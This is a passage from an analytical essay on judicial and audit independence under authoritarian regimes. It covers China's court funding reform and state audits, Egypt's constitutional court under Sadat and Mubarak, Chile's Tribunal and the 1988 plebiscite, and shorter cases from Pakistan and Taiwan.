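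The province had taken over basic salaries and routine costs, but not the bonuses that made up a third to a half of a judge's income in the richer cities. Local governments still paid these, but now as a favour. They also paid for most court clerks, who were in short supply. In one city, 80 to 90 percent of clerks worked on short contracts with the city or its districts. Courts still needed local help with land and buildings.

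In less wealthy places, some local governments used the reform as an excuse to stop paying bonuses, and courts had to beg for them. A prosecutor whose office had gone through the same change complained that "now the local party-state has us by the throat". Before the reform, the office had routinely received its bonuses.

Meng Ye attributes the failure to the way the party governs. At each level, the party committee directs the courts along with every other part of the government. A provincial high court that needed money for the county courts had to ask the province's finance department, which had no duty to obey it. The county's party leaders still expected the county court to help them with local problems. One court president reportedly volunteered to persuade residents to leave a street that the government wanted to demolish. His staff worked evenings on the resettlement agreements, and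 each received a bonus worth two months' salary.

The interviews and the statistics can both be right. Meng Ye shows that judges still depended on the county, but Liu and colleagues show that their rulings in company lawsuits changed anyway. A fall of 3.3 points is small enough that many judges might not have noticed it. Four places in the south-east cannot represent the whole country, but they show how a local government can keep control of a court after losing formal power over it. Dual leadership creates a similar problem for Chinese auditors and party inspectors.

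### What published judgments leave out

Both large studies relied on published judgments. Courts were supposed to post nearly all their judgments, but they overlooked some, and the rules let judges withhold others, including any that might have a "corrosive" effect on society. Liu and colleagues estimate that 21 percent of first-trial civil cases were missing, falling to under 10 percent in later years.

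Published judgments from lawsuits against the government had much larger gaps. Cao and colleagues estimated how many were missing from the serial numbers that each court gives its documents. If a court has published 50 judgments and the highest serial number is 100, it probably issued about 101, so about half are missing. On average, courts had published only 52 percent of these judgments.

The gaps would create a false effect if courts began publishing more government defeats after the reform. Cao and colleagues found no significant change in how much courts published, and the effect was at least as large among courts that had published more than half of their judgments. The defeat rates in some courts' annual reports also roughly matched those in the published judgments, though only 197 annual figures were available for comparison. These checks make a false effect less likely.

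Publishing judgments gave the central government a way to monitor local courts. Chen, Liu and Tang argue in *Judicial Transparency as Judicial Centralization* that it let the Supreme People's Court get information directly instead of through the judicial hierarchy, and that local courts responded strategically. A judge who knows that Beijing and the public will read her judgment may write it with them in mind, or withhold it.

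Even a complete set of judgments would not include the lawsuits that people were too frightened to bring. Cao and colleagues also excluded rulings on procedure, so a complaint dismissed for a faulty form would not appear in their figures.

A judgment also doesn't show whether it was enforced. In one city Meng Ye studied, the customs office won a lawsuit to evict a hotel company that had stopped paying rent. The company had earlier threatened protests, and the hotel was still open more than half a year after the judgment. Liu and colleagues found no general change in how often losing companies disobeyed court orders, so the reform does not seem to have made this problem worse.

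Outside researchers may struggle to study later years. Liu and colleagues report that in 2024 an internal database for court staff replaced the public website, after published judgments had helped set off several protest movements.

### Choosing judges in Pakistan

The Chinese reforms changed who controlled judges' careers or which cases they heard, but the party still chose the judges. In Pakistan, by contrast, a constitutional amendment moved the selection of judges from the president to other judges. Cao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sultan Mehmood, which found that the change significantly reduced the number of rulings in the government's favour.

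This goes further than the Chinese evidence, because the head of state, rather than a county official, lost the power to appoint judges. It still does not show that the new judges could stop the president from doing something he badly wanted, because the extra defeats may have come in routine disputes.

### Judges who avoided the ruler's review

A ruler can also control judges by reviewing their decisions. In *The Law or the Career?*, Howard Liu, Su and Wang (2024) studied this in Taiwan, where military courts tried political dissidents during the repression from 1949 to 1991. These judges were not independent in the usual sense, since they worked inside the military and the president could intervene in their cases.

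In October 1956 the government limited presidential review to cases with sentences of more than 15 years. Howard Liu and colleagues compared sentences from shortly before and after this change, when the cases and the political situation should have been similar. They found that judges became less likely to impose sentences of more than 15 years. The effect was strongest for moderately serious offences, for which the law allowed sentences both above and below 15 years. Judges had less room to give sentences below 15 years in the gravest cases, and doing so might have attracted suspicion.

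Howard Liu and colleagues interpret this as quiet disobedience by judges who wanted to decide cases according to law without risking their careers. The sentences alone don't show why judges did this, though prisoners received shorter terms whatever the reason. A judge might have stayed below 15 years simply to avoid the trouble of a review, and the president may not have minded, since he had given up reading the lesser cases.

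*Judicialization of Repression*, another study of Taiwan's military trials, found that the lower authorities considered cases more carefully after years in which President Chiang Kai-shek had overturned or sent back more verdicts. It also found that their verdicts were then more likely to match his preferences.

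## How far a court can reach: Egypt and Chile

China's reforms made judges tougher on county officials, whom the central leadership was content to see lose. The constitutional courts of Egypt and Chile went further and struck down laws governing the rulers' own elections, and both rulers obeyed. Egypt's president then packed the court and stayed in power for another decade. Chile's general lost a vote and left office.

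### Why Egypt created a strong court

*Law versus the State* (Moustafa 2003) traces Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court to the damage done under Gamal Abdel Nasser, who dominated the country from the 1952 coup until his death in 1970. By the mid-1960s Nasser had nationalised almost the whole private sector, and in 1969 he dismissed more than 200 judges and other judicial officials.

His successor, Anwar Sadat, needed private money and at first tried to attract it with promises. A 1971 law and a new constitution both protected private property, and a 1974 law offered foreign companies tax exemptions and another guarantee against nationalisation. Over the decade, Egypt received only about $442 million in foreign direct investment. Less than a fifth of the money invested under the scheme went into industry, where a factory takes years to pay for itself.

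Investors had good reason to hold back, because the ruling party controlled parliament and could go back on any promise it made. Mustafa Khalil, the prime minister when the court's law passed in 1979, told Moustafa that Sadat was most concerned about this problem. The government had already circulated eight weaker drafts. Most gave the judges short renewable terms, and one made the court purely advisory. By 1979, foreign debt payments were taking 51 percent of export earnings, and Sadat accepted a court that could annul his laws.

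Khalil was speaking two decades later, and a lawyer who helped draft the law also remembered pressure from Egypt's own legal profession. But the failed promises and weak drafts that preceded the court support the account that investors mattered most.

The Egyptian government used other courts to monitor its officials. *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (Moustafa 2007) describes how the government strengthened the administrative courts in 1972 and 1984 so that citizens could sue officials and expose corruption.

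### Judges who chose their colleagues

Egypt's president formally appointed the constitutional court's judges. For each vacancy, the chief justice and the judges as a body each nominated a candidate for him to choose between, but in practice both always nominated the same person. The law let him appoint any qualified jurist as chief justice, but for two decades he always chose the court's most senior judge.

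Judges served until age 66, and only their colleagues could discipline them. The court controlled its own budget. The law also barred its judges from consulting for ministries, which often paid other judges more than their salaries.

The court could review a law only when a judge in another court referred it, usually because a litigant had asked.

### Property rulings, welcome and unwelcome

The court first did the work Sadat wanted. It reviewed Nasser's nationalisation laws, allowed thousands of people to claim compensation, and struck down limits on how much they could claim.

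The court also made unpopular decisions that the government had been avoiding. Rent controls had left some tenants in central Cairo paying about three dollars a month for a good apartment. In February 1997 the court struck down a law that froze commercial rents at their 1977 level and let a tenant's family inherit the lease. The ruling affected at least 800,000 tenants. The government quickly passed a new law that kept most of them in place but raised their rents by up to 10 percent a year. This gave the government its reform and let it present itself as the tenants' protector.

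By 1998 the court had 92 petitions against the sales tax, and the justice minister estimated that losing could cost the state up to $2.3 billion. That July, President Hosni Mubarak, Sadat's successor, issued a decree that denied refunds to anyone who did not already have a case before the court. Lawyers and opposition newspapers protested for months. By February 2001 the court had received 18 challenges to the decree and had ruled on none of them.

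Mubarak weakened the court's protection of property when that protection became expensive. Investors could easily have overlooked the change because he had neither closed the court nor seized anyone's factory.

### Election rulings and the court's allies

In 1987 and 1990 the court found national election laws unconstitutional. The rulings forced the government to dissolve the People's Assembly, the lower house of parliament, and hold early elections under new rules.

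These rulings went against Mubarak's government. He had allowed a handful of opposition parties, and their leaders controlled who could stand for election. After the rulings, candidates could run without a party. The Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that could not get a party licence, ran its members as independents. Mubarak's party kept winning, but it had to rely more on fraud and intimidation.

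The court needed allies because it depended on others to bring it cases. Some of its early rulings restored banned politicians to public life and defended the elected leadership of the lawyers' association. By 1995, ten of Egypt's 13 opposition parties owed their legal status to judges, although nine of them had won it in the administrative courts.

Human rights groups became the most systematic litigants. The Center for Human Rights Legal Aid, founded in 1994, started 500 cases in its first full year and 1,616 in 1997. To challenge a law on trade union elections, it filed 50 cases in lower courts and asked each judge to refer the law to the constitutional court. Ten of the cases reached the constitutional court, which struck down part of the law within months. Foreign donors paid for most of this work.

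In 1999 Egypt's government passed a law that let it dissolve associations that threatened "national unity". The Supreme Constitutional Court struck down the law in June 2000. At the end of that month, the authorities arrested Saad Eddin Ibrahim, a professor who was organising volunteers to monitor the coming election. Days later the court ruled that judges must supervise the polling stations, in a case that two candidates had brought ten years earlier.

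The timing may have been deliberate. Moustafa's unnamed sources said the court had privately warned the government that it would release damaging judgments if its independence came under attack. The judges could therefore use a long-delayed case as a threat.

This ruling is nearly enough to show that a court constrained a ruler. The government had just introduced its own, much weaker reform, under which one judge would oversee six to eight polling stations. Mubarak gave way within a week of the judgment. By all accounts, the voting inside the polling stations was finally clean.

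Mubarak limited the damage by other means. The interior ministry assigned the judges to polling stations, and many of them came from the prosecution service, which the executive controlled. Each received a bonus of about $1,700. Police arrested Brotherhood campaigners and, in the last round, blocked roads up to three kilometres from the polls. The opposition still won more seats than at any time since 1990, but Mubarak's party kept control of parliament.

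### What the court left alone

Egypt had been under a state of emergency almost continuously since 1967. This allowed the government to try opponents in Emergency State Security Courts, whose verdicts defendants could not appeal in the ordinary courts. In 1984 the constitutional court upheld this arrangement, reasoning that the constitution provided for state security courts. It dismissed 41 similar challenges six months later and another 30 over the following year.

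Even the security courts were sometimes too independent for the government. In 1990 one of them acquitted the Islamist preacher Omar Abdel Rahman and 48 of his followers after hearing that they had confessed under torture. Two years later Mubarak began sending civilians to military courts, where officers on two-year renewable appointments tried them in secret. By April 1995 he had sent 483 civilians to these courts, which had sentenced 64 of them to death.

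In January 1993, at the government's request, Egypt's constitutional court interpreted the military justice law as giving the president the widest possible power to transfer cases to military courts. Defence lawyers for the Brotherhood asked the court in 1995 whether that law was constitutional, and it had still not answered when Moustafa wrote in 2003.

The court could defend newspapers and opposition parties because the government could still imprison whomever it liked, a combination Moustafa calls "insulated liberalism". In Moustafa's view, the court survived for two decades by leaving the regime's core interests alone and helping with its economic reforms.

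This explanation combines two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that the government tolerated an independent court because it had other courts for the cases it cared about most. The history of the military trials supports this well. When the security courts began acquitting people, Mubarak moved his cases to military courts and left the constitutional court in place.

The other claim is that the judges held back to protect themselves. Awad al-Morr, a former chief justice, told Moustafa that Egyptian politics had "red lines" that everyone understood, which suggests that the judges' restraint was calculated. But they also had legal reasons for restraint, since an earlier supreme court had upheld the military justice law, and some of them may have thought the government was right.

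"Core interests" is also hard to define. If the term means whatever a government will punish a court for touching, then any court that survives has, by definition, avoided them. Military trials are a fair example of a core interest because the government had shown how much it valued them before the court had to decide. Elections are harder to classify because the court ruled on them in 1987 and 1990 and kept its independence, but ruled on them again in 2000 and lost its independence the next year.

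The Egyptian court was cautious and never ruled against the military trials, but Mubarak took control of it anyway.

### How Mubarak took control of the court

Mubarak first weakened the people who might have defended the court. By 1996 the government had neutralised the lawyers' association. It then cut off rights groups' foreign funding, and a security court sentenced Ibrahim to seven years in prison. The Egyptian Organization for Human Rights had to close four regional offices and cut its Cairo staff by 60 percent.

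When the chief justice retired in 2001, Mubarak passed over the court's own judges and appointed Fathi Naguib, the second most powerful official in the justice ministry. Naguib had drafted the associations law that the court had struck down the year before. He soon recruited five more judges, which increased the size of the court by half.

This was all legal, and only custom had kept the president from doing it before. He had always been free to choose the chief justice, and neither the constitution nor the court's founding law fixed the number of judges.

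Moustafa thinks the government acted then because the court had become less useful. Economic reform was slowing, so the government had less need for judges to dismantle socialist laws, while rights groups were bringing more political cases every year. In 2007 the government amended the constitution so that judges no longer had to supervise every polling station, which also undid the 2000 ruling.

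### From Mubarak's fall to 2026

Mass protests forced Mubarak out in February 2011, and a council of generals took over. The following year the court again dissolved parliament, this time one that Egyptians had chosen in a competitive election. Fadel (2018), in *The sounds of silence*, argues that this and other rulings helped wreck the transition to democracy and eased the way for the military coup of July 2013.

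The court struck down an election law that the generals had issued. This was formally a defeat for them, but the ruling also removed an elected body that competed with them for power.

The 2014 constitution, adopted after the coup, gave the judges more formal control than they had ever had. According to Egypt Justice, a website about the country's legal system, it let them choose their chief justice from the court's three most senior deputies, leaving the president only a ceremonial role. Amendments in 2019 gave the choice back to the president, who now selects from the five most senior.

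The court still occasionally rules against repressive laws. In 2016, it struck down part of a law restricting protests. *An Egyptian Court Just Struck Down Part of a Repressive New Law* (Hamzawy and Brown, 2016) predicted that the judgment would have little effect in the short term.

On 3 January 2026, Egypt's top constitutional court upheld the main definitions in the 2015 anti-terrorism law. According to the state news agency's report, published by Egypt Independent as *Egypt’s top constitutional court upholds anti-terrorism laws, rejects challenge*, the judges found the definitions clear and the penalties proportionate, and held that the constitution and Egypt's treaties oblige the state to criminalise terrorism.

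Others find Egypt's terrorism law far from clear. In *When Terrorism Has No Fixed Meaning*, the Egyptian human rights lawyer Selim (2026) points out that it covers acts meant to harm "national unity" or "social peace", and that the United Nations Human Rights Committee has expressed concern about terms this broad. Cases that prosecutors call terrorism go to special prosecutors and special panels of judges. Monitors from the Egyptian Front for Human Rights followed two of these panels during 2025 and counted 21,802 decisions to renew a suspect's detention and no orders for release.

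Prisoners who win release may be named in a new case on much the same allegations. Police in the 1990s used a similar trick, moving a prisoner to another jail and registering him for another 30 days of detention. Rights monitors documented 7,891 instances of this between 1991 and 1996.

The government can still lose cases outside security matters. Ahram Online's *Egypt top court overturns drug authority’s 2023 decision over constitutional violations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the court annulled a decision by the head of the drug authority to replace the official lists of controlled drugs. The law gave that power to the health minister. Al Manassa reports that criminal judgments based on annulled provisions count as if they had never happened, which may matter a great deal to the people convicted. For the president, the court is acting as a check on subordinates, in this case an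 agency head who exceeded his authority.

Even in economic cases, the court now sometimes helps protect the state from lawsuits. *A Ruling Ten Years in the Making* describes how the court upheld a 2014 decree that sharply restricts lawsuits over government contracts. Adly Mansour, the interim president who issued the decree, had previously been the court's chief justice.

### Chile's obedient judges

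Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, in September 1973. The four commanders who formed the new Junta closed Congress and the country's three-year-old constitutional court, but left the Supreme Court's judges in office.

Chile's military rulers had little to fear from the courts. Thousands of petitions were filed on behalf of detainees, and the courts frequently rejected them, Verdugo (2021) recounts in *How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It*. In 1981 the Supreme Court's president told relatives of people who had disappeared in custody, "I don't believe they exist", according to *The Case of Pinochet*.

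Chile's ordinary judges did almost nothing to restrain Pinochet's dictatorship, even though elected governments had appointed many of them. In *Judges beyond Politics in Democracy and Dictatorship*, Hilbink (2007) set out to explain why they supported him so strongly. Fadel, drawing on Hilbink's work, describes a professional ideology of staying out of politics, which in practice meant deferring to whoever governed.

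### The 1980 constitution and its Tribunal

The Junta promised an eventual return to democracy but would not say when. An early draft of its constitution made Pinochet president for 16 years. Advisers warned that this would look like a broken promise, so he agreed to split the period in two, with a plebiscite in 1988 on who should govern for the second half. The Junta would name a single candidate, and voters would answer yes or no.

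Chilean voters approved the constitution on 11 September 1980, in a plebiscite that fell well short of democratic standards, and it took effect six months later. Barros (2002), in *Even Custom Shoes Bind*, notes that the opposition and foreign critics thought it merely a way to legitimise continued dictatorship.

The constitution also created a seven-member Constitutional Tribunal. The Junta had to submit certain important laws to it for approval, including those on elections, so the Tribunal could review these laws without anyone bringing a lawsuit.

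On paper, Chile's Constitutional Tribunal was much less independent than Egypt's court. The Supreme Court chose three of the seven members, Pinochet and the Junta chose one each, and the National Security Council, which Pinochet led, chose the other two. Members served eight-year renewable terms and published their dissents, so the Junta could see how each had voted before deciding whom to keep. They worked part-time and could hold other jobs, even as legal advisers to the Junta.

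For the most part the Tribunal did what the Junta expected, including banning political organisations. Its members surprised the Junta over the plebiscite.

In 1985 the Junta submitted a bill for an Electoral Court, the only court that could oversee the plebiscite, but under the bill it would start work after the plebiscite was over. A clause in the constitution appeared to permit this. On 24 September a majority of the Tribunal nevertheless ruled that the Electoral Court had to exist first. They reasoned that the constitution promised a public electoral system, and that a plebiscite without a court to oversee it would have no legitimacy. Eugenio Valenzuela, who wrote the opinion, was one of the National Security Council's appointees.

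The Tribunal went on to rewrite much of the electoral law. In 1986 it struck down 12 provisions on voter registration and limited an official's power to cancel registrations. The next year it made it easier to fund and advertise new parties. In 1988 it required the Junta to set a date for the plebiscite. The Junta's bill had allowed a vote any time between 30 and 60 days after the Junta named its candidate, which would have made campaigning against him harder.

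The Junta obeyed each time. It nominated Pinochet, who lost on 5 October 1988, and the military handed over power in March 1990.

Nobody can say whether Pinochet would have won without these rulings. He had won in 1980 under rules that gave his opponents little protection, which suggests that the rules mattered. But the opposition also had eight years to organise before the 1988 vote, and that year it could advertise on television, which some commentators think decided the result.

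### Barros's argument: no commander could change the rules alone

Barros accepts that a dictator ruling alone can escape his own rules, but denies that Pinochet ruled alone. The heads of the army, navy, air force and national police governed together, and during 1974 and 1975 they agreed to make laws only by unanimous vote.

If the head of the army wants to abolish a rule that the head of the navy likes, the rule survives even if the other two commanders side with the army. Each commander may dislike some rules, but he knows that the others cannot change the rest without his agreement.

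The veto protected the commanders from one another, but it protected no one outside the Junta. Barros stresses that before 1981 no institution could stop the commanders when they agreed, and the courts did not stop the killings and disappearances.

In the late 1970s Pinochet tried to take over the Junta's lawmaking power. The navy and air force commanders resisted, and Barros interprets the 1980 constitution as the compromise that ended the dispute. It kept the Junta in place but stopped it from amending the constitution on its own authority. From then on, the Junta faced some limits that the Tribunal could enforce even when all four commanders agreed.

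Barros had unusually good evidence for a study of a secretive regime. A retired officer lent him the Junta's verbatim minutes, which record how the commanders argued in private, where they had less reason to pretend to respect the law.

The unanimity rule still needs explaining, since Pinochet commanded the army and might have ignored it. Barros argues that Chile's services had always been separate, each with its own chain of command. This leaves open how much the rule itself constrained Pinochet. Pepinsky's warning that institutions may only reflect deeper relations of power applies here, because the three other commanders had armed men of their own and would have been hard to push aside under any rules.

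An individual commander was easier to remove. Gustavo Leigh, the air force chief and a critic of Pinochet, lost his place on the Junta in 1978. The veto would have done little to constrain Pinochet if he could replace anyone who disagreed with him, but Leigh's successor, Fernando Matthei, also came to disagree with him in public. This suggests that the air force kept some independence whoever led it.

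### Other explanations for Pinochet's defeat

Many scholars have thought that Pinochet dominated the regime, partly because he controlled promotions in the armed forces. On this view, he obeyed the Tribunal because he expected to win. The official polls were favourable, and he did not believe the others, including one in June 1988 that put "No" ahead by 41 percent to 37. A supervised victory would also have been more convincing than a rigged one.

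This may explain much of what Pinochet did before the vote, but it cannot explain why he accepted the result, since by then he knew he had lost. On the night of the plebiscite, Matthei told reporters that "No" appeared to have won, before the government had admitted it. To cancel the result, Pinochet would have had to act against at least one of his fellow commanders. That fits Barros's account better than the view that Pinochet ruled alone.

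Verdugo thinks Barros goes too far in comparing the regime's internal limits to constitutional government, and puts more weight on the regime's civilian supporters. Defying the Tribunal would have divided them. Many had taken the promise of a return to democracy seriously, and some welcomed the 1985 ruling because it would make a victory for Pinochet legitimate.

Disobeying the Tribunal would also have damaged a constitution that the military wanted to keep. The constitution provided for unelected senators and made it hard for a future president to dismiss military commanders. Officers had watched Argentina prosecute its former rulers and had reason to want such protection. Obeying the Tribunal helped to preserve the constitution, even at the risk of losing the plebiscite.

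Barros and Verdugo both argue that obedience to the court depended on divisions among the people Pinochet needed. Barros sees these divisions among the commanders and Verdugo sees them across the regime's wider coalition, and Matthei's conduct supports both accounts.

*The Case of Pinochet* treats the regime's legality as an elaborate facade. That is a fair description of the habeas corpus cases, in which courts stayed open but protected hardly anyone. It is a poor description of the plebiscite, because Pinochet lost the presidency through the regime's legal procedures.

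### Can judges defy a dictator and get away with it?

Scholars often advise courts under authoritarian rule to avoid confrontation, as Moustafa thinks Egypt's did. Verdugo uses the Chilean case to argue that judges can win even important cases if disobeying the judgment would hurt the ruler more than losing. They can do this by basing the judgment on something the ruler needs to preserve. Pinochet could not attack the Tribunal's reading of his constitution without weakening the constitution, which Verdugo calls a "constitutional paradox".

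Verdugo's argument is partly circular. It infers from the Junta's obedience that disobedience would have done the Junta too much harm, so the obedience cannot also serve as evidence of that harm. Better evidence comes from before the plebiscite. By then Matthei had praised an agreement between moderate supporters and opponents of the regime on a different path to democracy, and the navy's commander had favoured a civilian candidate over Pinochet. A judge in 1988 could have seen that the regime was divided, but the signs were less clear in 1985, when Valenzuela wrote the first and most important ruling.

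Egypt's court seems to have constrained Mubarak in a similar way in 2000. It based its election ruling on the text of Egypt's constitution, and Mubarak, who liked to present his government as law-abiding, obeyed the judgment and even praised it in parliament. But he could still punish the court without defying the ruling, by waiting for the chief justice to retire and then using a power of appointment that the law already gave him.

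The Chilean regime retaliated in much the same way. When Valenzuela's term ended, the National Security Council declined to reappoint him and chose a more conforming right-wing replacement. Verdugo acknowledges that this was a mild reprisal. But by then the plebiscite was over and the military was preparing to hand power to civilians, whereas Mubarak still had almost ten years to benefit from the court he had packed.

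## Who receives the findings: state auditors

Whoever first receives a state auditor's report may be able to soften, delay or withhold it. The constitutional courts of Egypt and Chile, by contrast, ruled in public, so neither country's ruler could pretend that he had won. In China, the department under audit sees the draft report, and the head of the government it belongs to sees the result before any legislator does.

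### From the annual plan to the published report

In its 2021 audit law, the National People's Congress set out the formal steps for a city audit office to examine how the city's finance bureau carried out the previous year's budget. To learn how such audits work in practice, Xiao, Yang and colleagues interviewed 14 current and former officials, including auditors, legislators and finance officials, for *Institutional Arrangements and Government Audit Independence in China* (2016).

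An audit first has to be in the year's plan, which the city government usually decides. A deputy head of one city audit bureau said that auditors avoid proposing subjects that could make trouble for the head of the government, and that the head can also steer them away from other subjects. The plan often leaves out income from land sales, off-budget funds and local government debt. Auditors sometimes examine these, but the results never reach the legislature or the public.

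Auditors normally give the finance bureau three days' notice. They can demand its accounts and electronic data, and the bureau may not refuse. The auditors must then show the bureau their draft and allow it 10 days to comment. This lets the bureau correct honest mistakes, but it also shows the bureau which findings to fight. Some departments get influential people to lobby the audit office. A provincial audit official thought the system's biggest problem was at this stage, when auditors take account of the views of both the department and the government leader responsible for it.

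The audit office then issues its report and can order the finance bureau to return money. If the bureau rejects an order about the budget, it can ask the city government, which it is part of, for a final ruling. The city government cannot easily hide the finding from higher levels, though, because the audit office must also send its report and order to the audit office one level up.

The city government presents a summary to the standing committee of the local People's Congress once a year. A deputy chair of one such committee estimated that less than 40 percent of the problems found by auditors reached the legislators. Under the supervision law (*Law of the People's Republic of China on Supervision*, China Daily, 2016), the legislators' comments go back to the government for handling. Publication is the last step and is optional.

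The national audit also goes to the cabinet before the legislature. On 11 June 2026, the cabinet discussed how to correct the problems in the 2025 accounts, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). The national legislature's standing committee heard the audit report on 23 June.

Accounting researchers often define an auditor's independence as the probability that he reports a problem once he has found it. Suppose a city's departments misspent money in 100 ways last year. The audit plan covers 50 of these problems, and the auditors find 30. They report all 30 to the mayor, but the legislature learns of 12. By this definition, the auditors' independence is 100 percent if we count the problems reported to the mayor, and 40 percent if we count those that reach the legislature. Neither figure reflects the 50 problems outside the audit plan.

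### Why auditors go easier on their own government

Xiao and colleagues distinguish between top-down audits, in which a city's auditors examine a county, and parallel audits, in which they examine the city's own departments. Several interviewees thought top-down audits more independent. A county's leaders cannot cut the city auditors' budget or block their promotion, but the city's finance bureau can restrict the audit office's funding, and the city's personnel department can affect the office's staffing and its officials' careers.

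One provincial audit official complained that auditors often clashed with other departments and that government leaders had to settle the disputes, usually at the cost of the auditors' independence. The heads of these departments also compete with the chief auditor for promotion. Sometimes the mayor or a deputy has personally approved the irregular spending. Everyone interviewed agreed that in those cases auditors ignore the problem, or record it but leave it out of the report. The head of a county audit bureau said, "The current audit system does not audit government heads."

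The National Audit Office is in the same position when it examines ministries, because they also work under the Premier. One of its officials told Xiao and colleagues that the office was independent of the ministries and very open, though he admitted that some ministries quietly resisted and personal connections had some influence. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but other interviewees also thought that independence declined at lower levels of government.

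### What officials and experts thought of the system

Xiao and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 1,498 people and received 402 valid replies. The respondents included legislators, finance officials, auditors, academics, company managers and party officials. Between 76 and 95 percent agreed with each of six statements about government control. One was that state auditing in China is really internal auditing, the kind a company's own staff do for its managers.

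At least 79 percent of respondents agreed that the system lacked independence and did not fully disclose its findings. More than 82 percent agreed with each criticism of the information that reached the People's Congress. But between 53 and 63 percent also agreed with each of six supposed advantages of government control, such as faster action on audit results.

These are opinions, so they cannot show how many findings auditors dropped. The researchers recruited some respondents through organisations and people they knew, and only about 28 percent of those they reached sent a usable reply. People who saw more government control also saw less independence, but the same person answered both sets of questions, and someone who dislikes the system may agree with any criticism of it. The pattern held in every group, including the auditors themselves, which gives it some support.

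The questionnaire did not confirm that independence is greater at the centre. Respondents from central government offices gave much the same answers as everyone else, perhaps because they were judging the system as a whole.

### A high score on paper

Accountability Lab, a non-governmental organisation, notes that the Supreme Audit Institutions Independence Index gives China a high rating. The World Bank compiles this index largely from legal and institutional features, such as an audit office's mandate and its access to records. China's audit law does well on many of these. It forbids any administrative body, organisation or individual to interfere with an audit, bans retaliation against auditors and guarantees their funding. But the same law places the National Audit Office under the Premier's leadership.

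The index and the questionnaire therefore measure different things, much as the formal and behavioural measures of judicial independence do. Accountability Lab also quotes a less favourable score from the 2021 Open Budget Survey, which gave China 56 for oversight by auditors, against a world average of 63.

Internal auditing can still be useful to a ruler. A company's owner employs internal auditors to find out what the managers are doing, and would gain little from auditors who feared those managers. *Public sector audit in the absence of political competition* (Mir, Fan and Maclean, 2017) concluded that Chinese state auditing resembles internal auditing but may still make officials more accountable as managers.

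### Audit storms and the party's commission

In June 1999 China's auditor general, Li Jinhua, shocked the legislature's standing committee with a list of offences by central departments. Eighteen had failed to disclose 1.73 billion yuan of revenue, and 20 had illegally kept 5.66 billion yuan of public funds. The audit office began publishing some findings in 2003. Its June 2004 report prompted a wave of press investigations, and newspapers began calling the yearly uproar an "audit storm".

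Some Chinese commentators argued that the storms made reform unnecessary, because an audit office inside the government had shown it could challenge powerful ministries. Xiao and colleagues reply that many of the same abuses came back year after year. The ministries were also subordinate to the top leadership, and nothing in the storms went against that leadership. Li reportedly said that the strongest support the party leadership and the cabinet could give auditors was not to interfere. Local audit chiefs had trouble copying him because their own leaders might interfere.

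In 2018 the top leadership took a more direct part in state auditing. The CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) created a Central Audit Commission to set audit policy and review the annual audit report on the budget. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, heads the commission, and the Premier and the head of party discipline inspection were his deputies at its first meeting. Xinhua's *Xi stresses auditing’s role in Party and State supervisory system* (2018) reports that this meeting approved the audit report on the 2017 budget on 23 May. The legislature received the report about four weeks later.

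The reorganisation also gave the National Audit Office the state planning agency's inspections of major projects and some of the finance ministry's budget supervision, as Hou Kai, the current auditor general, told the National People's Congress Standing Committee in 2021. With Xi as their patron, auditors may find it easier to stand up to a minister. But they have less chance of embarrassing Xi, because his commission reviews the report before the legislature does.

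At a national conference in January 2026, the audit office said that Xi had given written instructions on important matters auditors had brought to him. It also described working with the budget staff of the National People's Congress Standing Committee to follow up serious findings. It described a campaign against people who pried into audits or interfered with them, which suggests that the lobbying had not stopped.

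### The reports of 2025 and 2026

Each June the auditor general reports on the previous year's accounts. The figures below, in billions of yuan, cover the central departments that auditors examined most closely. The 2024 figures come from the National Audit Office's published results, *中央部门单位2024年度预算执行等情况审计结果*, and the 2025 figures come from Hou's report to the National People's Congress Standing Committee.

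| | 2024 accounts | 2025 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Central departments examined | 42 | 39 |
| Subordinate units examined | 252 | 225 |
| Budget money they received | 620.0 | 620.6 |
| Problem money in the departments themselves | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Problem money in subordinate units | 27.7 | 10.7 |

In both years, most of the problem money was in subordinate units, such as publishing houses, foundations and professional associations. The National Audit Office (审计署) described this as a continuing shift of violations from ministries to the units below them. The same pattern would appear if auditors treated ministers more gently, or if a larger share of the money passed through subordinate units, and the totals do not separate these explanations. They also do not show whether better conduct caused the fall in 2025, since the auditors examined a different set of bodies.

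The top-down audits produced blunter findings. Caixin's *China Audit Reveals Billions of Rural Funds Diverted for Local Debt* (2026) reports that governments in dozens of counties had diverted nearly 28 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) of farm money to pay debts, support state-owned companies and cover basic running costs. A city's own auditors often avoid subjects such as local debt, so the central government had good reason to send auditors who did not work for the county.

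The government also reports large corrections. According to Hou's report to the National People's Congress Standing Committee, officials had corrected problems from the 2024 audit involving 1.41 trillion yuan and punished more than 3,690 people by the end of April 2026. A year earlier, China Daily's *Audit uncovers misuse of funds, tightens oversight* (2025) reported 654 billion yuan and more than 4,100 people for the 2023 audit, so the sum involved more than doubled while the number of people punished fell.

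"Corrected" can mean anything from returning stolen money to rewriting a rule. The audited bodies report their own corrections, though auditors follow them up. In January 2026 the audit office said it had gone back during 2025 to check corrections and dealt severely with faked ones. Auditors pass the most serious cases to other authorities, including the party's investigators. Between May 2025 and the June 2026 report, they passed on more than 260 cases involving over 1,100 people.

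### What audits change

Liu and Lin (2012), in *Government Auditing and Corruption Control*, compared Chinese provinces from 1999 to 2008 to see whether auditing reduces corruption. Auditors found more irregularities in the more corrupt provinces, and corruption was lower where governments did more to correct what auditors had found. A province whose leaders take audits seriously may also fight corruption in other ways, so the corrections may not be the cause of the lower corruption.

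*Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring* (Chu, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence. The researchers compared audits of the same city under different provincial chief auditors. They calculated that audits found 38 percent less questionable money when the chief auditor came from that city.

State-owned companies manipulated their earnings more when the chief auditor came from their city, which suggests that they expected leniency. This makes it less likely that officials simply behaved better under a chief auditor who knew the city well. The study therefore shows that a stricter auditor can change how companies behave. It also shows a weakness of top-down audits, since these chief auditors went easy on their home cities even though they worked for the province.

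### Egypt: dismissed by decree

Chinese auditors rarely report findings that embarrass the ruler. Hisham Geneina, who ran Egypt's Central Auditing Organization, did so in December 2015, when a newspaper quoted him as saying that corruption had cost the country 600 billion Egyptian pounds, then about $76 billion, that year alone. Geneina said the newspaper had misquoted him and the figure covered four years.

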